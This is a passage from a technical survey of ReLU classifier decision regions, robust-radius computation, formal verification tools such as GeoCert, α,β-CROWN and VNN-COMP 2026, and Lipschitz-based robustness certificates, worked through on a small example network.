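max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 3)

exceeds 0.5 on two separate intervals, from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5.

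The limit of one bounded component also holds for argmax with two classes, because the difference between the logits is a single output with a threshold at zero. It fails for three classes. For example, a network with one input can have two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to |x|. If the logits are 0, 1 − |x| and |x| − 2, the first is largest where |x| is between 1 and 2, so the first class has two bounded components. With a third class, a class's region in feature space can be a slab instead of a half-space, and the folded image of the input space can pass through a slab several times.

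*Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) gives a test for whether a region is bounded. A nonempty polyhedron Wx ≤ v is bounded exactly when x = 0 is the only solution of Wx = 0 and some positive multiples of the rows of W add up to zero. A linear programme can find these multiples. For the triangle above, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which already add up to zero, so moving away from one side always brings a point closer to another.

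Ponomarchuk and colleagues apply the test to activation regions and note that these are all unbounded if the network has fewer hidden units than inputs. The test also works on the pieces of a class region, since these are polyhedra too, and the class region is bounded if every piece is bounded.

### Far from the data

Some argmax regions always extend to infinity, because every ray eventually stays in one class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this. Activation regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. There are only finitely many of these regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one.

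In that last region, the logits at αx have the form α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ, where vᵢ and aᵢ are the effective weights and offset for class i. If one class has a strictly larger slope vᵢ · x than all the others, its lead over them grows without limit as α increases, and its softmax probability tends to 1. If several classes share the largest slope, the network predicts the one with the largest offset when α is large, and the probability of that class tends to a limit below 1. When no two classes have the same effective weights in any activation region, such ties occur only for a set of directions with measure zero.

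Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical weights in a normally trained network. But the example network has them in the quadrant where both units are inactive. Its logits there stay at 1, 0 and −1, so it predicts class A with probability 0.67 however far the input is from the origin. Along the positive x1 axis, the logits have slopes 0, 1 and 2, so the probability of class C tends to 1 as x1 grows.

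Valid images can't be arbitrarily far from the origin, because their pixels lie between 0 and 1. To see whether the effect matters at realistic distances, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the results to valid pixel values and counted how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained to have low confidence on and around noise images.

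| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, noise-trained | Confident after clipping, ordinary | Confident after clipping, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Noise training greatly reduced confidence on valid images, but scaling up the inputs still led to high confidence on all four datasets, as the theorem predicts. Dividing all logits by a constant doesn't prevent this, because the top logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. In networks built from radial functions exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), centred on the training points xₗ, all outputs instead fade to zero far from the data, so every class's probability tends to 1/K.

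### Why a distance limit may not bound the inputs

A readout that accepts only features within a distance r of a prototype has a bounded accepted set in feature space, but the set of inputs it accepts can still be unbounded. If the example network accepts features within 0.5 of the prototype (1, 0), it accepts every input with x1 = 1 and x2 ≤ 0, such as (1, −1000), because the ReLU maps x2 to zero and the features are exactly (1, 0). With the prototype (1, 1) and the same limit, both units are active on the whole accepted set, so the accepted inputs form a disc.

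In general, the features eventually become an affine function of distance along a ray. If they keep changing, their distance to the prototype grows without limit and the readout eventually rejects the input. So a ray can stay accepted indefinitely only if the features stop changing along it. Such rays always exist if the first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs. With 784 pixels and 200 first-layer units, for example, the input can move in at least 584 independent directions without changing any feature, so every nonempty accepted set is unbounded.

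### Paths and loops in trained networks

The theorems leave open whether the regions of large ReLU classifiers are connected. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, searched for paths between images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, assigns to the same class. Their algorithm first tries the straight segment between two images. If part of the segment lies outside the class, the algorithm moves the midpoint into the class, unless it is already there, and repeats the process on the segments joining the midpoint to each endpoint.

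They tried 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. The first image was an ordinary one, and the second was another ordinary image, an adversarially altered image from another class, or altered random noise. The algorithm found a path for every pair, with about 10 intermediate points on average. The paths were about 0.01% longer than the straight segment. A path with a single bend at its midpoint would be that much longer if the midpoint were moved sideways by 0.7% of the distance between the images.

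The regions are not convex. A random weighted average of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more usually didn't. The paths don't prove that the regions are connected, because Fawzi and colleagues checked only closely spaced points on them. Success on 1,000 pairs also can't rule out small separate components that the sampling missed.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, suggests why nearly straight paths stay inside a class when tiny perturbations can leave it. In two CIFAR-10 networks, it identifies the 200 directions, out of 3,072, in which the border bends most across many images. The part of an adversarial perturbation along these directions had 60–64% of the perturbation's length, compared with 25% for random noise and only 9–10% for the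 difference between two images. Moving from one image to another therefore largely avoids the directions in which the network is most sensitive.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extend the test from paths to loops. A connected region may still have a hole, like the one in a ring, that prevents a loop from shrinking to a point. They join four images of one class into a loop and try to fill it with a surface that stays in the class. If sampled points on a patch leave the class, the procedure splits the patch into four and moves any new interior corners back into the class. It stops when every patch passes the check or is smaller than about half a grey level per pixel.

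The procedure filled all 6,000 loops from six ImageNet classifiers, two of them transformers, and all 2,000 from two trained CIFAR-100 networks. The CIFAR-100 networks use ReLU and have 65,536 units in their first layer for 3,072 inputs, so none of the width theorems explains the result. In comparable networks with random weights, the procedure filled only 877 of 1,520 loops within the same limits. Swaminathan and Akgün had to shift the logits of these random networks to get a variety of classes.

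As a control, they used an artificial region with a known hole. The procedure correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less. A few points on a filled surface can still lie outside the class, as 6 of 8,450 points did in a denser check of two surfaces. The surfaces may also pass through arrays that are not valid images.

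### Consequences for the robust radius

Knowing that a class region is convex, connected or bounded gives no lower bound on the robust radius. Class A's region in the example network is convex, connected and unbounded, but the input (0.5, 0.4) is only 0.07 from its border in the l2 norm. Multiplying all first-layer weights by 10 shrinks every class region towards the origin by a factor of 10. Each region keeps whichever of the three properties it had, but every scaled point is 10 times closer to the border than the original point was.

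If a class region is bounded, so that no two of its points are more than D apart, then no input in it has a robust radius above D/2, because the region can't contain a larger ball. When a class region is disconnected, an input's robust radius is at most its distance to any other component of the region, because the straight segment to that component must pass through another class.

Filling loops within a region doesn't rule out small pockets of another class either. In three or more dimensions, a loop can slide around a ball-shaped pocket and still shrink to a point, so a region could pass the loop test even if every image in it were close to such a pocket.

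## Computing the distance to the nearest other class

Two inputs in the same class region can have very different robust radii. The radius is easy to compute if the nearest other class lies within the input's own activation region, where the logits are affine, but hard if that class lies further out.

### The distance inside one activation region

Suppose argmax assigns the input x to class i. Within x's activation region, each logit has the form zⱼ = vⱼ · x + aⱼ, where vⱼ and aⱼ are the effective weights and offset. Classes i and j tie on a hyperplane, and a perturbation δ reaches it if it closes the gap between the two logits:

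(vᵢ − vⱼ) · δ = −(zᵢ − zⱼ).

Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the gap. It states that |w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖* ‖δ‖, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, and some δ always attains equality. The distance from x to the hyperplane is therefore

dⱼ = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖*.

The dual of l2 is l2. The dual of l-infinity is l1, because changing every coordinate by ε can change w · x by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If two classes have the same effective weights, their gap is constant in this region, so they tie either everywhere in it or nowhere.

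At the input (0.5, 0.2), both hidden units of the example network are active and the logits for A, B and C are 1, 0.7 and 0, so the network predicts A. The effective weights are (0, 0) for A, (1, 1) for B and (2, 0) for C. The l2 distance is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212 to the boundary with B and 1/2 = 0.5 to the boundary with C.

The smaller of these distances is guaranteed to be the robust radius only if no face of the activation region is closer. The same formula gives the distance to a face, with the hidden unit's input in place of the logit gap. Here the faces are x1 = 0, at distance 0.5, and x2 = 0, at distance 0.2. The second face is closer than the boundary with B, so the formula alone can't rule out a nearer class boundary beyond that face.

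There is none here, because the nearest of the three faces of A's whole region is 0.212 away. At (−0.01, 0.5), however, the formula fails. Only h2 is active there, so B's logit is x2 and the formula puts the boundary at distance 0.5. But the face x1 = 0 is 0.01 away, and beyond it B's logit also grows with x1. The true radius is therefore 0.36, and the nearest boundary point is (0.245, 0.755).

### Certificates from one region

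Croce and colleagues turn this comparison into a certificate. Let d_B be the distance to the nearest face of the activation region, and let d_D be the smallest of the K − 1 distances dⱼ.

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact robust radius, because the nearest tie lies inside the region.
- If d_B < d_D, then d_B is a lower bound, because the class can't change before the perturbation leaves the region.

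The certificate is therefore the smaller of the two distances. Whether it is exact can depend on the norm, as it does at (0.5, 0.2):

| Norm | Nearest tie in the region | Nearest face | Certificate | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| l2 | 0.212 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.212 |
| l-infinity | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Singla and Feizi derive the same l2 bound and call it the simplex certificate. They stress that it has a closed form and is differentiable, so training can increase it directly. But an input close to any face gets a tiny certificate, even if the class is the same on both sides. At (−0.01, 0.5), it certifies a radius of only 0.01, although the nearest other class is 0.36 away.

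For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi also give a certificate that ignores the faces. It takes the smallest logit gap at x over all activation patterns, including patterns that cannot occur and patterns in which units are partly active, with any value between 0 and 1. It then divides this gap by an upper bound on the norm of the effective weight difference. In the example, this gives 0.5/√2 = 0.354 at (−0.01, 0.5), close to the true radius, and exactly 0.212 at (0.5, 0.2). In deeper networks the gap is no longer linear in the activation pattern, and the minimisation becomes difficult.

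### Training for larger regions

In networks with ordinary training, activation regions are so small that one-region certificates are nearly useless. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss that pushes both kinds of border away from the training points:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The constants γ_B and γ_D are the target distances. The penalty uses a signed d_D, which is negative if the network misclassifies the point, so misclassified points always add to the penalty. With both targets at 0.3, the input (0.5, 0.2) contributes 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.63 if its true class is A. In practice, training averages each term over several of the nearest hyperplanes and uses fewer of them as it proceeds.

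In a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the one-region certificate gave the exact l2 radius for over 99% of traffic-sign test images after this training, compared with 1.1% after ordinary training. The share after this training was only 11% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 0.2% on MNIST. For convolutional networks, it was below 0.1% on all three datasets.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, then regarded as one of the best, found perturbations at least 10% longer than the exact radius for 18.5% of the traffic signs, and 235% longer in the worst case. An attack can therefore greatly overstate an input's robustness.

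Larger activation regions also help other verifiers, because fewer hidden units switch on or off near each input. Croce and colleagues measured the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed perturbation. Attacks give a lower bound on it and verifiers an upper bound. For a convolutional MNIST network and l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1, the results were:

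| Training | Error without perturbation | Robust error, lower bound | Robust error, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Penalty | 1.65% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Penalty and adversarial | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, may well have produced the most robust of these networks, but the verifiers could not certify its robustness on any image. Training with the penalty reduced accuracy somewhat but made it possible to prove how robust the network was.

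Both terms of the penalty matter. When Croce and colleagues dropped the term for the faces, the average length of perturbation needed to attack an MNIST network stayed at 1.69, but the average provable radius fell from 0.69 to 0.35.

### Searching through adjoining regions

If the nearest face is closer than the nearest tie, we also have to search other activation regions. Within any one of them, finding the nearest input where a given rival class ties or leads is still a convex problem. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) formulates it as a quadratic programme for l2 and a linear programme for l1 and l-infinity. The constraints keep the perturbed input inside the region and require the rival's logit to be at least as large as that of the original class.

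Croce and Hein solve this problem in randomly chosen regions around the best perturbation found so far. On two small MNIST networks, an exact solver confirmed that their attack found the shortest perturbation for all 50 test images. But a random search can't prove on its own that no shorter perturbation exists. Following the border from region to region is also difficult, because the nearest point within a region usually lies where several faces meet, and the number of regions that touch such a point grows roughly exponentially with the number of faces.

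GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, visits regions in order of distance, which makes the answer exact:

1. Start in the activation region of x. Compute the distance from x to each face of the part assigned to x's class, and put the faces in a queue ordered by distance.
2. Remove the nearest face from the queue.
3. If another class begins on the other side, stop. The distance to this face is the robust radius.
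4. Otherwise, cross into the adjoining region, add its faces to the queue and return to step 2.

Step 1 computes distances to the faces themselves, not to the hyperplanes that contain them, so each distance requires solving a convex programme. The algorithm is correct because the segment from x to the nearest border point crosses only faces nearer than that point, and the search crosses all of these before it removes the border from the queue. Until then, the distance to the latest face is a valid certificate that grows as the search continues.

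At (0.5, 0.2), the queue starts with the face x2 = 0 at distance 0.2, the border with B at 0.212 and the face x1 = 0 at 0.5. The search crosses x2 = 0 into the quadrant where only h1 is active. The other faces of the part of A in that quadrant are x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, whose nearest points are the corners (0, 0) and (1, 0), both at distance 0.54. The border with B is now first in the queue, so the search stops with a radius of 0.212 after visiting two of the four regions.

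Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that separate handwritten 1s from 7s. In l2, it took 4.8 seconds per image on a network with 70 hidden units and 21.9 seconds on one with 40. GeoCert was slower on the smaller network because its running time depends on the number of regions near the input. A mixed-integer solver, which represents each unit's state as 0 or 1, found the same radii in 4.0 and 5.8 seconds, respectively.

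GeoCert's advantage was that its lower bound grew as it ran. On a network with 60 hidden units, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert's bounds were higher on every image tested, for instance 2.25 against 2.0. The comparison somewhat favours GeoCert because the solver tested only radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which rounds its bounds down.

Lim and colleagues made the search faster with LayerCert, an algorithm that explores the regions of the first layer before dividing them by the second, and so on. It solves fewer convex programmes, and those for early layers have fewer constraints. On a network with three layers of 20 units, the fastest version of LayerCert solved 613 programmes per image in 23 seconds, while GeoCert solved 3,298 in 212 seconds. With three layers of 50 units, all the methods exceeded the half-hour limit on at least one image.

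GeoCert must visit every region that comes closer to x than the nearest border. Lim and colleagues bound the computation by the number of activation regions times the computation needed to solve one convex programme. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, and the search covers more of them when the robust radius is larger. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* uses a similar region-by-region search to explain why a network did not choose another class, and describes enumerating all regions as infeasible even for most small networks.

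### The readout as a verification query

Most verifiers check whether a fixed set of inputs, such as a ball around x, contains a counterexample, which is an input with a forbidden output. They don't compute the robust radius, but repeating the check with different radii brackets it.

For argmax, the network keeps class i throughout the ball if the K − 1 inequalities zᵢ > zⱼ all hold at every input. A counterexample violates at least one of them, so the query is a disjunction, a list of conditions joined by "or":

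zⱼ ≥ zᵢ for some j ≠ i.

A verifier can solve K − 1 separate problems, finding the smallest value of zᵢ − zⱼ in the ball for each other class j. If all K − 1 minima are positive, the network predicts class i throughout the ball. Alternatively, the verifier can solve one joint problem by minimising the smallest of the K − 1 differences over the ball. A few extra ReLU units can compute the smallest difference inside the network.

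Each separate problem can ignore the remaining classes. If classes i and j tie at a point where a third class scores higher, class i has already lost its lead somewhere on the segment from x to that point, so a true border point lies nearer to x. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* proves that ignoring the third classes leaves the radius unchanged for every continuous classifier with a unique top class at x. In the example, A and C tie at (1, 0.2), where B scores higher than both, but B already overtakes A at (0.8, 0.2) on the segment from (0.5, 0.2).

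The predicted class depends only on logit differences, so we can compute them in the last affine layer. Let wⱼ be the readout weights of class j and bⱼ its offset. For a fixed class i, we replace the layer's K rows with the K − 1 rows wᵢ − wⱼ and use the offsets bᵢ − bⱼ, where j ≠ i. The network then outputs the differences directly.

Merging makes no difference to an exact solver, but it can greatly improve approximate bounds. At the input (3, 0.5), the example network picks C, with logits 1, 3.5 and 5. If each coordinate can change by up to r, C's logit is at least 5 − 2r and B's is at most 3.5 + 2r. These separate bounds are enough to prove that C stays ahead of B only when r is below 0.375. The merged layer computes zC − zB = h1 − h2 − 1, which is at least 1.5 − 2r, so its bound proves the same for r up to 0.75, the exact radius. The separate bounds are looser because they allow h1 to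 be low in C's logit and high in B's at the same time.

The query depends on the readout. A nearest-prototype readout in l2 and a decoder that uses inner products with the raw logits each only need their affine layer added before the comparison. With K separate thresholds, a counterexample is an input where at least one label changes, so there are K problems with one inequality each.

Hamming decoding is harder because a counterexample needs more than one wrong bit. A class whose codeword differs from the correct one in seven positions becomes nearer when at least four of those seven bits are wrong. There are 35 ways to choose four bits out of seven, so this class alone adds 35 cases, each with four inequalities that must hold together. Instead of listing these cases, a mixed-integer solver can represent each bit with one variable and count the wrong bits.

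A test that checks each bit separately takes less computation. With the 15-bit code for ten digits, which corrects three errors, the class cannot change if at least 12 bits provably match its codeword throughout the ball. The test can fail on a robust input, because the bits it can't certify may never be wrong at the same point in the ball.

For a readout with rejection, the query depends on whether a rejection counts as a failure. Suppose the readout accepts a class only if its logit exceeds every other logit by at least m. If rejection counts as a failure, the network must keep accepting class i, so the K − 1 inequalities become zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ m, and only the offsets change. If rejection is harmless, a counterexample must make the readout accept a rival class j, so zⱼ must exceed all K − 1 other logits by at least m, not just zᵢ. For example, if m is 1 and the logits of classes i, j and k are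 0, 2 and 2, the readout rejects the input, but a query that compares only i and j would wrongly return it as a counterexample.

A limit on the softmax probability or on the l2 distance to a prototype gives the accepted set a curved boundary, so linear inequalities can't describe it exactly. A verifier can use membership in a polyhedron inside that set as a sufficient condition, or bound the nonlinear function itself.

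### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Jordan and colleagues cite the result for the l-infinity norm.

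Checking is quick given the activation pattern of a counterexample. The network is affine on the corresponding region, so solving a linear programme finds an input there that meets the linear conditions.

To see the hardness, consider the satisfiability problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of m clauses such as "p or q or not r". Take one input xⱼ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and write "not xⱼ" as 1 − xⱼ. A network with one hidden layer can compute

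S = m − Σ max(0, 1 − s) − Σ (xⱼ − max(0, 2xⱼ − 1)),

where the first sum runs over the clauses, the second runs over the variables, and s is the sum of a clause's three entries. The term for a variable is zero only if xⱼ is 0 or 1, and otherwise positive. The term for a clause is zero only if s is at least 1, so that at least one of its entries is true. S therefore reaches m exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause.

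At the centre of the cube, where every input is 1/2, S is m minus half the number of variables. Deciding whether an l-infinity perturbation of up to 1/2 can move S across a threshold at m therefore solves the satisfiability problem, so verification is hard even with two classes and a single hidden layer.

Lim and colleagues cite a proof by Weng and colleagues (2018) that even approximating the radius to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem size is NP-hard. Jordan and colleagues describe this as a result for the l1 norm. These hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a given trained network is hard to verify. Some networks are much easier to verify than others, such as those trained with the penalty of Croce and colleagues.

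### Bound propagation

The leading verifiers avoid visiting regions one at a time by bounding the network over the whole ball. A hidden unit whose input has the same sign throughout the ball causes no difficulty. If its input t can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU lies between two straight lines:

αt ≤ max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l),

for any α between 0 and 1. Starting from a logit difference, the verifier works back through the layers. It replaces each such unit with the upper line if the unit lowers the difference, and with the lower line if the unit raises it. The result is an affine function g that is never above the true difference in the ball. If w is the weight vector of g, its minimum over the ball of radius ε is g(x) − ε‖w‖*, by the same inequality that gave the distance to a hyperplane.

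At (0.5, 0.2), this method can certify more than the one-region bound of 0.2. In the l2 ball of radius 0.21, x2 ranges from −0.01 to 0.41, so h2 can switch off. The upper line gives

h2 ≤ 0.976·(x2 + 0.01),

and therefore

zA − zB ≥ 0.990 − x1 − 0.976·x2.

The right side is 0.295 at the centre. Its weight vector has norm 1.397, so it can fall by at most 0.2935 in the ball and stays positive. The gap between A and C is also positive throughout the ball. This proves that the class doesn't change within a radius of 0.21, without considering the ball's two activation regions separately.

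When the bound is too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound. It splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unit is active and one where it is inactive, and recomputes the bound for each with tighter lines. If it splits on every unit that can switch, each case lies in a single activation region, where the logits are affine. In the worst case the search takes as long as enumerating every region, but a good bound can rule out many regions at once.

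α,β-CROWN combines these steps on graphics processors. Its developers describe it in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The program adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds and includes the conditions from each split in the next bound. It adds further linear constraints where they help, and uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

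### Approximating the inputs that produce an output

A verifier can also work backward from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce them, called the preimage of that set. The logit vectors that argmax assigns to one class form a polyhedron, whose preimage is the class region in input space. Computing this preimage exactly means collecting a polyhedron from every activation region, so practical methods approximate it from outside or inside.

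The affine bounds from the previous method give such approximations. If the affine function g is never above zA − zB in the ball, then the half-space g ≤ 0 contains every input in the ball where B's logit is at least as large as A's, so it is an outer approximation. An affine function that is never below zA − zB gives an inner approximation. For a class defined by K − 1 inequalities, the intersection of the K − 1 half-spaces approximates the part of its region inside the ball. A Hamming class needs a separate approximation for each orthant or group of orthants.

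With a ball of radius 0.3 around (0.5, 0.2), the outer half-space is

x1 + 0.833·x2 ≥ 0.917,

which is 0.192 from the centre. The lower line with α = 1 gives the inner half-space x1 + x2 ≥ 1, which is 0.212 away. The nearest input where B catches up with A must lie between these distances. In this case the inner bound is exact, because the border crosses the part of the ball where both units are active.

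Lim and colleagues use an outer half-space to speed up LayerCert. They start the search at the point in the half-space nearest to x and ignore all faces outside the half-space. On a network with two layers of 50 units, this reduced the average number of convex programmes from 1,620 to 378 and the time from 112 to 24 seconds.

INVPROP and PREMAP approximate the preimage itself. INVPROP uses the conditions on the output to tighten the bounds on the inputs and hidden units, and returns an outer approximation. PREMAP splits the input set into smaller pieces and approximates the preimage from inside or outside by a union of polyhedra. Such a union can follow a non-convex class region, which a single polyhedron can't. Among the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, CORA repeatedly shrinks a set that encloses all unsafe inputs, and NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples when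 an exact analysis is feasible.

### Verifiers in 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks with 3,618 queries in total.

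α,β-CROWN came first. Its team, led by Huan Zhang, had already won four times in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. In second place was Vibecheck, which a team from Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth.

The networks are far larger than those in the early exact searches. GeoCert's network with 70 hidden units had about 9,000 parameters, and its network with 40 hidden units had about 16,000.

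| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| CORA (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 30 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

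Verifiers may not be able to answer every query about a network listed in the table. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 however many queries it solves, so the ranking doesn't show the share solved. Difficulty depends on the radius, how the network was trained and how many hidden units can switch within the ball, so size alone is a poor guide to it.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, helps show which queries are easy. It runs one attack and then two forms of bound propagation, without branching, and finished ninth.

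The queries follow the scheme described above. Ladner and colleagues require robustness to be written as a disjunction that is true if any other class wins, and each alternative in a query can contain several inequalities. Agate, an early-stage tool, merges the network and the whole query into a single model, as in the joint formulation. The query language VNN-LIB 2.0, new in 2026, also allows nonlinear operations and comparisons between several networks, so it can express a wider range of readouts.

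The competition can check counterexamples but not proofs. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a false claim of robustness, but the false claim goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Rounding errors complicate even checking a counterexample, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the networks run in floating-point arithmetic. Under the scoring rules in place since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if its input and the outputs computed by a fixed reference program meet the conditions exactly. If the outputs miss by up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands.

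## What the readout weights contribute to a certificate

A verifier examines each input separately, and a single query can take minutes. A Lipschitz constant gives a weaker certificate, but it takes only one forward pass. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for all x and y, so that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Norms are l2 here unless stated otherwise.

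Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are composed. An affine layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix (the spectral norm), and the ReLU's constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid L for a ReLU network, though it is often far too large. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that almost every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers. Finding one that is both proven and small is difficult.

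### The formulas

Class j can overtake class i only if the gap zᵢ − zⱼ falls to zero. If the gap has Lipschitz constant Lᵢⱼ, reaching zero requires a perturbation of size at least (zᵢ − zⱼ)/Lᵢⱼ. The smallest of these values over all other classes j is a certificate. The formulas for argmax differ only in how they bound Lᵢⱼ.

- **The logit vector as a whole has constant L.** Since the distance to a tie in output space is the gap divided by √2, Lᵢⱼ is at most √2·L and the certificate is margin/(√2·L). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this form.
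- **Each logit separately has constant L.** The top logit can fall by L‖δ‖ while the rival rises by L‖δ‖, so the certificate is margin/(2L).
- **The feature map has constant L, and class i has readout weights wᵢ.** The gap is (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h plus a constant, so the certificate is the smallest value over j of (zᵢ − zⱼ)/(L‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖).

A network with one output f and a threshold at zero changes its decision only where f reaches zero, so the certificate is |f|/L.

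The √2 comes from the l2 norm. Brau and colleagues give the general factor as the q-th root of 2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and both inputs and logits are measured in the lp norm. This factor is 2 for l-infinity and 1 for l1.

The same reasoning applies to other readouts. In the table, Lᵢ is the constant of logit i alone, and L is the constant of the logit vector or, for prototypes, of the feature map.

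| Readout | Certificate |
|---|---|
| K separate thresholds at zero | Smallest \|zᵢ\|/Lᵢ |
| Argmax that rejects margins below m | (margin − m)/(√2·L) for staying accepted |
| Nearest prototype in l2 | Smallest (‖h − pⱼ‖² − ‖h − pᵢ‖²)/(2L‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖) over j |
| Hamming decoding that corrects t errors, output an exact codeword | The (t + 1)-th smallest \|zᵢ\|/Lᵢ |

The last row holds because bit i can't flip within a radius of |zᵢ|/Lᵢ. If the perturbation is smaller than the (t + 1)-th smallest of these radii, at most t bits can be wrong, and the decoder corrects them.

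### The same input under each formula

The example network's feature map has constant 1, and its readout weights are (0, 0) for A, (1, 1) for B and (2, 0) for C. At the input (3, 0.5), the logits are 1, 3.5 and 5, so the network predicts C with a margin of 1.5 over B.

| Formula | Bound on how fast zC − zB can change | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logits, one constant for all | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.375 |
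| Separate logits, each with its own constant | 2 + √2 = 3.41 | 0.44 |
| Joint logit vector | √2 × 2.29 = 3.24 | 0.46 |
| Joint logit vector, centred weights | √2 × √2 = 2 | 0.75 |
| Readout weights | ‖(1, −1)‖ = 1.41 | 1.06 |

The last value is the exact robust radius, the distance to the line x2 = x1 − 1. (Class A is further off under every formula.)

The fourth row shows the effect of subtracting the average weight vector, here (1, 1/3), from the weights of all three classes. This centring shifts every logit equally, so the decisions stay the same, but the spectral norm of the readout matrix falls from 2.29 to 1.41. Centring never increases this norm, so it can improve a certificate from the joint formula and never weakens it. It doesn't change the readout-weights formula, which contains only differences of weights.

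If the feature map's constant is too pessimistic, no readout formula can correct for it. At (−5, −5), both hidden units are inactive, and the output does not change over a large region around the point. The nearest point of another class is 6 away, yet the readout-weights formula certifies a radius of only 1/√2, or about 0.71. The radius is this small because a global constant must cover the steepest part of the network, even for inputs far from it.

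### Why √2 is not a penalty

It can look as if a one-output network gets a radius of |f|/L while argmax loses a factor of √2. The two are the same thing in different units. With two classes and a logit vector with constant L, define the single output

s = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The vector (1, −1)/√2 has length 1, so s also has Lipschitz constant L. Its certificate |s|/L equals margin/(√2·L). Conversely, a single output f with Lipschitz constant L can be written as the logits f/√2 and −f/√2. This pair of logits has Lipschitz constant L and margin √2·|f|, so the certificate is again |f|/L.

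The factor 2 for separate logits can make the certificate looser than necessary. If two logits have perpendicular gradients of length L, their difference changes at a rate of at most √2·L, but the formula assumes 2L. The factor is exact when the logits are f and −f, because one falls as fast as the other rises.

Randomised smoothing has the same structure. If p is the smoothed probability of a class under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues show that the separate-logits formula gives the standard smoothing radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two classes. With only two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the radius reduces to the one-output formula, σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁).

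### Simplex weights

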